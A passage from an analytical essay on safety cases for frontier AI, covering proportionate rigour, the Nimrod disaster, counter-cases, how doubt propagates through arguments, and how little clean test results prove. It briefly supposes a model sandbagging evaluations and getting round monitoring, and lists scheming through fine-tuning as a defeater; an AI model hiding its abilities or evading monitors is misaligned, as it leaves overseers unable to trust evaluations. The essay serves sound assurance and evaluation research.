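The scales for severity and controllability carry over to AI quite well, but the exposure scale makes sense only for accidents. The thresholds for deaths and damage in AI safety cases are already meant to express severity. Controllability resembles what Bloomfield and Rushby call the criticality of the decision, meaning how much harm would happen before anyone noticed that the decision was wrong, and whether anyone could then undo it. Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights, so publishing them needs a stronger case than hosting the same model. Exposure to accidents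 will often be high when a model has millions of users, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable at a vast scale. But attackers choose their conditions, so a developer shouldn't get credit for the fact that ordinary users hardly ever find a weakness.

When a system needs less assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby would let a developer weaken a claim or provide less evidence for it, but not simply delete a supporting claim, because the claim above it would no longer follow. For instance, the developer of a low-stakes product might replace an outside elicitation team with an internal review, but it would still have to claim that elicitation was adequate and say why.

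Calculating the risk stops helping when the possible harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a release carries even a negligible chance of human extinction, its severity seems infinite, and then so does the risk. They turn to a principle from British law, under which the operator must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" and may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the principle can guide a decision only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe.

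Much of the apparent conflict between the standards disappears if the rigour required is proportionate to the risk. A sketch that guides research needs little rigour, since nothing dangerous happens if it is wrong. Releasing a model that its own developer thinks might help to kill thousands of people needs the most rigour, but developers mostly have scores from black-box tests, the kind of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby trust least. Developers can reduce how much the tests have to prove by restricting who uses the model and making the release easy to reverse.

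### A case written to confirm safety

A strict standard doesn't protect people if those applying it have already decided what they want to find. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably escaped and reached a hot-air duct. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which was supposed to identify this sort of danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important hazards.

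The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence supervised the work, and the defence company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that all of them already believed the Nimrod was safe when they started, because it had been flying for more than thirty years. BAE Systems left many of the hazards open or unclassified, and the Ministry still signed off the work.

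Thirty years of flying was weak evidence of safety by the standard of Assurance 2.0, because the safety record would have looked much the same whether or not the aircraft had the flaw. The dangerous arrangement of fuel and hot pipes had been there for decades, and a fleet with such a rare but deadly flaw could easily fly that long without a disaster. Anyone who had seriously asked what the record would look like if the aircraft were unsafe might have noticed this, but everyone understood the task as documenting that the aircraft was safe.

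Haddon-Cave wrote that too many safety cases argued that a system was safe when they should have looked for what might make it unsafe, and that too many went unused once they were complete.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar objection to safety cases for AI. He expects that having to argue that a model is safe will harm researchers' thinking. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour, judge it leniently, and stop looking once they have enough. Commercial pressure strengthens these tendencies. Greenblatt would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues, whom Feakins and colleagues also discuss, fear that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case.

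Feakins and colleagues answer that these critics are describing "paper safety", a failure engineers know well, and that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a proper case, but the people who worked on the Nimrod also belonged to the engineering tradition. They had a hazard log and an independent adviser, so following the established method evidently doesn't guarantee the right attitude.

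Greenblatt's alternative still requires somebody to decide whether to release the model, and that person will have to reason from the evidence to a decision. If nobody writes the reasoning down, it can be just as biased and much harder to check. This objection doesn't affect his point about the order of work, though. A team that collects evidence before it knows what the case needs is less likely to collect only convenient evidence.

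### Who should argue the other side

Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias, the habit of reading information as support for what one already believes, as the main hazards in their field. Their strongest remedy is the counter-case, an argument that the top-level claim is false, which a different team can write. The second team has an easier job in one respect, because it needs only one strong defeater to refute the claim, while the first team has to deal with all of them. A team working on its own may raise doubts that have nothing to do with the original argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the case itself and turning each of its claims into a possible defeater. For the Nimrod, "the fuel system does not leak near hot pipes" would have become "the fuel system leaks near hot pipes", and someone would have had to find out where. When they proposed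 this in 2020, they described counter-cases as a novel idea still to be evaluated in use, so the effect on real decisions was hoped for but not yet shown.

Clymer and colleagues similarly suggest reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Haddon-Cave had earlier wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, so that the name alone would remind authors to look for danger. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that idea, and they criticise Clymer and colleagues for reviving it in so little detail. They are right about the history, but their criticism has little bearing on the newer proposal. Renaming the same document would probably change little, but Clymer and colleagues propose adding a second document by people who want to show that the system is dangerous, which is effectively a counter-case.

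The remaining reply is to take the work away from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify developers' claims about safety and security, using deep, secure access to unpublished company information. Outsiders have less reason to want a particular answer, although an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some. But Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had not properly done its job. He also concluded that outsourcing was part of the problem, because the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew things that those who wrote the safety case did not, and he wanted safety cases to be written in-house.

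For AI, this suggests leaving the safety case to the developer, whose staff know how they trained the model and where testing was limited, and having outsiders write the counter-case. The outsiders would need nearly the same access as the developer's staff, including to failed tests and abandoned training runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that costs rise with the level of assurance, so a developer would struggle to do this for every release, but it could do it for those that need the highest level.

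## How doubt about one item spreads to the conclusion

When an item of evidence weakens, the effect on the conclusion depends mostly on how the argument uses that item. If every premise is necessary, doubt about any of them also casts doubt on the conclusion. If the item belongs to one of two separate lines of support, the other line may be enough by itself. The difference can be calculated with elementary probability. Here, the doubt about a claim is the probability that it is false, so a reviewer who is 95% confident in a claim has a doubt of 0.05.

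### When every premise is necessary

The claim that a model can't help real attackers follows from low scores on hacking exercises only if the exercises demand the right skills, the testers tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities, and the model wasn't sandbagging. Suppose that these three premises and the scores together guarantee the claim, and that a reviewer thinks each premise has a 0.05 probability of being false.

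If the claim is false, at least one premise must be false too, because otherwise the premises would have guaranteed it. The doubt about the claim therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability can't exceed the sum of the three doubts, since the sum counts every situation in which a premise fails at least once (and counts a situation in which two fail twice). Writing *d* for doubt:

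*d*(claim) ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15

Then somebody reads the test transcripts and notices that the testers gave the model poor tools. The reviewer raises the doubt about elicitation from 0.05 to 0.30, so the bound rises from 0.15 to 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40. The same increase in doubt about sandbagging or the choice of exercises would have raised the bound by the same amount.

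This sum of doubts is valid whether or not the premises tend to fail together. A reviewer who assumes that they fail independently can multiply the confidences instead, but this lowers the doubt only slightly, to 0.143 before the discovery and 0.368 after it. The claim could still be true when a premise is false, because a badly tested model may happen to be harmless. A bound of 0.40 therefore means that the argument justifies at least 60% confidence in the claim, not that the model has a 40% chance of being dangerous.

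The bound becomes useless in a long argument. With twenty premises, each with a doubt of 0.05, it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, even though every premise looks well supported. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both the sum and the product for Assurance 2.0. They have since withdrawn that advice for general use because the calculated confidence in the top claim of a real case is always very low, almost regardless of the argument.

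### Two lines of support

A developer may have a second reason to think the release is safe, such as monitoring that would catch an attacker in time. Suppose either reason would be enough on its own, and the reviewer has a doubt of 0.10 about each. The conclusion loses its support only if both reasons fail. If they fail independently, the probability of that is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

But a model that hid its abilities during the tests could defeat both lines. It would be able to help attackers after all, and it might also know how to get round the monitoring. Say that this shared cause has a probability of 0.05 and always brings down both lines. The total doubt about each line is still 0.10, so in the other 95% of cases each line must fail with some smaller probability *q*:

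0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 0.053

If the lines fail independently in those remaining cases, the probability that both fail is

0.05 + 0.95*q*² ≈ 0.05 + 0.003 ≈ 0.053

The two results match only because of the numbers chosen. The second line cuts the doubt roughly in half, but it would have cut it to a tenth if the two lines were independent. Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from the shared cause, so more work on the separate weaknesses of either line would barely reduce it.

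Bloomfield and Rushby handle this problem with a side claim that the lines of evidence are diverse enough. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%, which makes 99.5% if the two are independent. They then multiply by 90% confidence in the side claim and get 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side claim is weak, but the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Under this formula, a reviewer would have more confidence without the static analysis. That can't be right, because the two lines together would give at least 95% even if they overlapped completely.

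They also show how much the argument's structure affects confidence in the conclusion by applying different formulas to the same three claims, with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The last column below gives each formula's result after the third claim has lost all its support.

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence | After losing the third claim |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, nothing assumed about dependence | at least 0.55 | no guarantee |
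| All necessary, independent | 0.61 | 0 |
| All necessary, each likelier once the earlier ones hold | 0.76 | 0 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Each sufficient, but completely overlapping | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each sufficient, independent | 0.997 | 0.985 |

The fourth row is an average, which makes sense if the three claims cover three situations and chance decides which one arises. If an attacker decides, the situation with the weakest claim is the one that matters, and the average hides that claim's weakness.

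### Ways to trace a change

The simplest sensitivity analysis removes one item at a time and checks whether the conclusion still has enough support. It needs no special theory and quickly identifies premises that the case can't do without. However, it can only remove items that someone has written down. With two lines of support, removing either one leaves a doubt of 0.10, so neither looks essential. Both lines depend on the assumption that the model didn't hide its abilities, but that assumption may not have its own node. Authors have to give a shared assumption its own node before anyone can test what happens without it.

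Removal also treats an item as if nobody had ever collected it, whereas a reviewer usually drops an item after learning something bad about it. If the developer had never built any monitoring, the doubt would be 0.10, all of it about the model's inability. If the developer built the monitoring and it failed, the doubt about inability rises to about 0.53, which is the probability that both lines fail (0.053) divided by the probability that monitoring fails (0.10). It rises because the failure of one line is a reason to suspect the shared cause, and an analysis that only deletes the monitoring would miss this.

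A Bayesian network does this kind of calculation on a larger scale. Each node represents something uncertain, and arrows show what depends on what. An analyst supplies probabilities for the nodes that have no arrows pointing to them. For every other node, the analyst supplies a table showing how likely each of its values is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Software can then fix any node at a chosen value and recalculate the others. In the example above, the shared cause would be one node, with arrows to both lines of support.

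Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for a software test in which the program and the oracle derive from the same specification. In their model, an incorrect program had about a 33% chance of passing the tests, largely because the oracle was poor. When they required the specification to be easy to test, the chance fell to about 13%. They admit they made up the probabilities, and value the exercise mainly for showing which relationships matter. An analyst also has to design the network by hand, because an ordinary safety case doesn't record how its premises depend on each other.

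Dempster-Shafer theory, a rival approach from the 1960s and 1970s, lets a reviewer leave part of their belief uncommitted. A reviewer might put 0.6 on a model being incapable of an attack, put 0.1 on its being capable, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The *belief* that it is incapable is then 0.6, and the *plausibility*, which counts everything not committed against the claim, is 0.9. If the reviewer learns that the testers ran the wrong test, the 0.6 can become uncommitted too. Belief then falls to zero while plausibility stays at 0.9. Unlike a single probability, this pair of numbers distinguishes losing evidence that the model is incapable from gaining evidence that it is dangerous.

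Dempster's rule assumes that the sources it combines are independent. Two sources that each put 0.9 on a claim and leave 0.1 undecided combine to 0.99. This is the same result as for two independent lines of support, and it is just as wrong if the sources share a cause. Analysts have proposed many alternative rules. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes a variant in which the analyst rates each leaf of the argument twice, once for the decision and once for how certain it is. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), which surveys both families of methods, found that one published Bayesian method gave no justification for its formulas, and called the measurement of confidence an open issue.

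Eliminative argumentation can work without probabilities. The analyst lists the defeaters in a case and looks for evidence to eliminate each one. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* gives the example of a program that may contain coding errors of a kind static analysis can detect. An analysis that finds no such errors eliminates this doubt. If the analyser turns out to have skipped half the files, the doubt returns, and the analyst can trace it up to every claim that relied on its absence. The reviewer then knows what to investigate, though not how much confidence remains. For an AI safety case, knowing what to investigate is often more useful.

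All of these methods take work, and some of it has to be repeated whenever the evidence changes. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) models how the effort changes as an argument grows. It finds that a newer method, Certus, takes less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory, but can require more complex decisions in the worst case.

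### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Engineers have long used two different components for the same job so that one can take over if the other fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, asked whether diverse arguments can increase confidence in a similar way. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out the mathematics for a simple case and found the analogy unreliable.

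Littlewood and Wright consider a safety system that must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it is needed. The argument that it does so has two lines of support, or legs. One is a long series of tests in which an oracle, which judges whether each test passed, found no failures. The other is a formal verification that the system meets its specification. Either the oracle or the specification could be wrong, and an expert who doubts one will probably doubt the other. Littlewood and Wright modelled this argument as a Bayesian network with six nodes and solved it algebraically to see how the answer depended on each assumption.

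Usually the second leg helps. With one plausible set of inputs, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045, which is still about three times the 0.014 that an analyst would get by multiplying the two doubts. In another example, the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. With that doubt held fixed, the final doubt depends on whether the oracle would be wrong in the same cases. It is 0.00022 if the oracle would be right in all of them and 0.098 if it would be wrong in all of them.

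With other inputs, passing tests can lower confidence in the system. One imaginary expert is 99.6% confident in the system before testing and 66.8% confident after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert expected the system to fail about four times in 10,000 tests if the specification was right. That rate is well within the claim, but it should have produced about seven failures in that many tests. An oracle that misses failures explains their absence better than a system far more reliable than expected does. The probability of a faulty oracle therefore rises from 0.6% to 47%, and because the expert thinks a faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, confidence in the system falls too.

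Adding a second favourable leg to the argument can also undo the benefit of the first. In the example below, each kind of evidence raises the expert's confidence on its own.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The expert thought that a system built to a correct specification had less than a 1% chance of passing verification, whereas in the model any system passes against an incorrect specification. A pass is therefore good evidence that the specification is wrong. It still raises the confidence of an expert who starts at 80%, because a system that passes against a correct specification is almost certainly perfect. The new doubt about the specification can lower confidence more for an expert who starts at 99.96%.

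Littlewood and Wright found these examples by numerical search, and they question whether any real expert would hold such beliefs. Some of the effect also comes from their deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that a faulty oracle never reports a failure. In their model, tests without a failure can't reduce confidence in a claim that the system is perfect. They take no position on how often the problem would arise in practice.

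It seems realistic that a favourable result in an AI test could lower confidence in the safety case by casting doubt on an assumption that other evidence shares. If a frontier model fails every exercise in an easy hacking set, a reviewer should be suspicious, because a broken scoring script or sandbagging explains the result better than a lack of ability. An analyst running a sensitivity analysis therefore can't assume that removing favourable evidence will only lower confidence. If confidence rises when an item is removed, the analyst should find out which shared assumption that item was casting doubt on.

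### Do the methods give sensible answers?

Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, checked whether the numbers that these methods produce can be trusted. Their 2016 paper, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, covers twelve proposed methods, most of them based on Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory. The proposers had typically supported their method with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, to make sure they had understood the method, and then changed it slightly. They reproduced the examples for ten of the methods and found a variant with an implausible answer for nine of the twelve.

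Zhao and colleagues illustrated one method with a system that is safe if the engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list, so the argument depends heavily on the list being complete. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, which means it was almost certainly incomplete, and the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety.

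Methods that average confidence across premises have a related fault. If an argument has one premise at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. Dividing the first premise into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything. Other methods err in the opposite direction and let one slightly weaker premise lower the result sharply.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method, Assurance 2.0, avoids the problem in these examples because reviewers calculate probabilities only after judging the argument logically sound, and no reviewer would accept a hazard list with 0.01% confidence. They also consider the divided premise contrived, since ten parts of a test campaign would each deserve less confidence than the whole. The first reply works for premises that are nearly certain to be false, but it is weaker for a premise with 60%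 confidence, which a reviewer might accept. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak premise among many.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such a method to test how robust a case is, because a small change in the output can mean either that the argument is robust or that the method is insensitive. An analyst who relied on Zhao and colleagues' method would have wrongly concluded that the case hardly depends on the hazard list, because the formula is insensitive to it. The same can happen with an average. If one of twenty necessary premises falls from 99% confidence to 30% while the others stay at 99%, the average drops only to about 96%, which makes the case look robust, but the sum of doubts rises from 0.20 to 0.89.

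Graydon and Holloway suggest trying any new method on extreme cases first. Before relying on a sensitivity analysis, an analyst should set confidence in a plainly essential premise close to zero and check whether confidence in the conclusion collapses. If it doesn't, the results for less obvious premises can't be trusted. It also makes sense to repeat the analysis under different assumptions about dependence, since those often affect the result more than the doubts themselves. A method can pass these checks and still be inaccurate, so Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses one to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

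### Putting numbers on the cyber case

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the defeaters in the cyber template and their own seven-day claim about taking the model offline. Many of the template's defeaters concern future human behaviour, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model, so no test can settle them. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing one of 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the spread of answers fell below ten percentage points. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

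They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. It was better calibrated on those questions than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They then ran it ten times on each of eight defeaters from the template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including that developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns, that evaluators choose convenient tasks under pressure, and that aggregated scores miss real capabilities. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme their way through fine-tuning, but a language model may not be the best judge of that. The ten runs mostly agreed to within a few percentage points.

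Barrett and colleagues regard this consistency as an advantage over human panels, whose judgements vary a lot. But fifty copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots, so their agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable but is weak evidence that 67% is right. Good calibration on Metaculus is also limited evidence, because cautious answers near the middle can be well calibrated without distinguishing much between events that happen and events that don't. Several defeaters are also so vague ("Serious attacks may stay undisclosed") that it is unclear what would count as a correct answer.

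For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues estimated 48% confidence that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, 81% that the developer revises the safety case within five days, and 56% that it then takes the model offline within one more day. The claim depends on all three steps. The doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) add up to 115%, which is more than 100%, so their sum sets no minimum on confidence in the claim. Multiplying the confidences gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that multiplication is exactly right here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

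Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in a fragment with only seven components. To reach it, a reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, whichever of the two methods they use. By the sum of doubts, each component can have a doubt of at most 0.05 divided by seven, or about 0.007. A case with fifty necessary components would need 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such figures for predictions about how people will behave, and they leave open whether arguments with several diverse lines of support would do better.

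Practitioners are sceptical too. Of the 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers assess confidence with techniques like those of Assurance 2.0, because the attempt improves the case even when the final number isn't credible. They also want common guidelines for assessing confidence, which frontier AI lacks, and outside "safety-case red-teamers" to look for defeaters. They would present confidence visually, where possible, to the executives who make the decision.

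They also propose an order for dealing with defeaters, based on how likely each one is to be true, how much it would damage the argument and its probability, and how much work it would take to resolve. This is probably the best use of the numbers, because a ranking can still be right when errors make the absolute figures meaningless. In the seven-day example, perfect revision of the safety case would raise overall confidence only from 22% to 27%, whereas perfect monitoring would raise it to 45% and perfectly reliable shutdown to 39%. These estimates are too rough to show whether monitoring or shutdown needs attention first, but both should clearly come before revision.

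## How much a clean test result can prove

Calculating how doubt spreads through a safety case requires a starting figure for each piece of evidence. Basic statistics can provide one for a very common kind of evidence, a test in which nothing went wrong. For example, testers send a model several hundred harmful requests, the model handles all of them safely, and the developer cites the result as evidence of safety.

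Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of such requests, independently each time. The probability of *n* requests in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sheet would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a model passes all 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests. A service that receives a million such requests a day could therefore fail 5,700 times a day and still be consistent with the test result. The bound means that a model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such tests, not that this model has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 0.57%.

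Showing the same bound takes many more trials if even one of them fails. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems trained by trial and error, showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail and 77 if one does.

### Why more testing runs out

The upper bound that a clean test result puts on a program's failure rate shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, testers need about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). They could skip the sampling if they had a mathematical proof that the program works on all but a billionth of the inputs it will receive, but developers of language models have no such proofs.

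*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that a long period without failure is only weak evidence of future reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving a million more.

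They admit that "no opinion" is hard to express mathematically and rather unrealistic, so they also considered an engineer who already had some confidence in the system. After 1,000 hours of testing, this engineer wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must have given it a 45.8% chance before the test began, so the test added 4.2 percentage points.

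Other kinds of evidence could justify that much initial confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found most of them weak. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose last ten models were all safe could therefore claim an 11/12 probability that the next one will be safe, but only if it resembles the others. Combining a good track record with a clean test helps, but not dramatically.

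When testers find a jailbreak and the developer trains the model to refuse it, the training may introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it didn't. Each repair also tends to improve reliability less than the last, because the most frequent faults show up first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the average.

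Littlewood and Strigini argued that the makers of extremely reliable software could not know they had it until it had been in use for a very long time, though they did not claim that such software is impossible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises the same difficulty. One answer is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Testers can demonstrate that rate with about 30,000 failure-free demands.

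### How far a clean sheet should move a reviewer

An upper bound tells a reviewer which failure rates the test makes implausible, but not how much more likely the model now is to be safe. Kaur, in the July 2026 preprint that also supplied the rule about costly errors, works this out with a likelihood ratio. One hypothesis is that the model has an elevated risk and fails at rate *p*. The other is that its risk is acceptable and it fails at a lower rate, *rp*. Kaur mostly sets *r* to 0.5, since a halving of the harm rate is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The ratio for a clean sheet on *n* prompts is

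Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

Elevated risk is on top here, so a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety.

Suppose the elevated failure rate is 0.001 per prompt and the acceptable rate is 0.0005. A model with the elevated rate would pass all 520 prompts in a test 59.4% of the time, and a model with the acceptable rate would do so 77.1% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77. After a clean result, a reviewer who began at even odds should therefore lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 0.77/1.77, or 43.5%. The change is small partly because the two rates are close, but even if an acceptable model never failed, the probability would fall only to 37%.

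The same formula shows how large a test needs to be. If the reviewer wants the odds of elevated risk to fall to a fraction τ of what they were, then Λ must be at most τ. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x* when *x* is small, gives

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

Halving the failure rate of interest therefore doubles the number of prompts. Kaur calculates these minimum numbers for *r* = 0.5:

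| Odds of elevated risk fall to | *p* = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts at even odds and will allow a release only at odds of 1 to 100 needs the bottom row.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed budget. When the prompts are fixed in advance, the strongest possible evidence of safety is no failures on the largest test the budget allows. Rescoring the answers or combining them into a grade cannot raise this ceiling, because it adds no information about the model.

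Solving the sample-size formula for *p* gives the lowest failure rate at which a budget of *N* prompts is enough:

*p*ₘᵢₙ ≈ −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

With 100,000 prompts, the threshold failure rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 if the reviewer only wants the odds to halve, and about 9 in 100,000 if they have to fall to a hundredth. Above the threshold, a test with no failures on some feasible number of prompts meets the standard, but below it no feasible number is enough, however varied the prompts are. Kaur proves both results, and admits that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to 1983. She does not say that biological weapons or any other category falls below the threshold, because nobody has reliable failure rates for them.

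The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, and automated tests can be much larger. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew more than three million outputs from each of five models by sending the same 313 requests 10,000 times each. But Kaur's formula counts independent trials, and these outputs provide a lot of evidence about how the models respond to those 313 requests but little about how they respond to any others.

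### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If exactly one of the *n* prompts produces a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio has two parts. The failure itself is 1/*r* times as likely under elevated risk, which is a factor of 2 when *r* is 0.5. The other *n* − 1 prompts are a slightly smaller clean sheet:

Λ₁ = (1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ⁻¹

Exactly one failure in 520 prompts is 1.54 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.001 as if it is 0.0005, so it raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 61%. On the logarithmic scale that Turing and Good used, this is 1.7 times as much evidence for the higher rate as a test with no failures would give for the lower one. The difference grows as the harm becomes rarer. When the rates compared are 1 in 100,000 and half that, one failure still nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a test with no failures hardly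 changes them.

For common harms, unlike rare ones, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. If a model with elevated risk fails on 1% of prompts and a model without it fails on 0.5%, the first should fail about five times in 520 prompts. A clean result would therefore be surprising, and it cuts the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 7%. Kaur correctly says that a clean result is then 1.4 times as strong as a single failure, but this is easy to misread, because a single failure is also evidence of safety at these rates. One failure is fewer than expected under either hypothesis, and it cuts the probability from 50% to 13%.

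A clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence at *p* ≈ ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)], which is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts. At twice that rate, a single failure is no evidence either way. The narrow range between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000 is therefore the only one where a failure points to danger but a clean result is stronger evidence.

All this applies to claims about how often a model fails. An inability argument is different, because a single success that testers can reproduce may be enough to refute it. If the procedure wrongly reports a success in 1 of every 100 tests of models that lack the ability, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 100. A clean result is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability, unless the testers know how often a capable model would have shown it.

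### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Red teams often report their attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. But a failed attack is evidence that a model is acceptable only to the extent that failure is more likely against an acceptable model than an unsafe one. In an example with invented figures, Kaur supposes that a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. With a fixed set of prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers.

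If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its success rate against unsafe ones is still 90%, but a failure now reduces the odds by only a third. Five failed campaigns together divide the odds by 7.6, which is less than one failure of the better campaign. (A caption in the preprint puts this difference at two orders of magnitude, which Kaur's own figures do not support.)

To measure how often their procedure finds a dangerous capability, testers need a positive control, meaning a model that they know has the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish that rate. It is even harder to measure how often the procedure succeeds against an acceptable model, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

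Testers also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur thinks that counting those messages as a hundred trials is the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in their own favour.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites without running any models. She used only the number of prompts in each suite, and based her assumed harm rates on the few published estimates. She then simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5%, and counted how often a standard significance test detected the difference.

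| Suite | Prompts | Chance of noticing that harm has halved |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Researchers usually want a chance of at least 80%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. None of the eight suites reaches 80% at these rates, but four do if the harm rate starts at 8%.

The suites do better at the easier task of ruling out a bad model. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts in a row, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a model that fails once in 1,000 requests, getting the chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. Such a model would pass every prompt in AdvBench 59.4% of the time and all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time.

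The audit compares the suites' sizes, not their quality. Neither the smallest nor the largest suite in the table measures how often a model produces harmful answers. The smallest, XSTest's safe prompts, measures unnecessary refusals, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur still compares all the suites because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim.

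### Whether the prompts resemble real use

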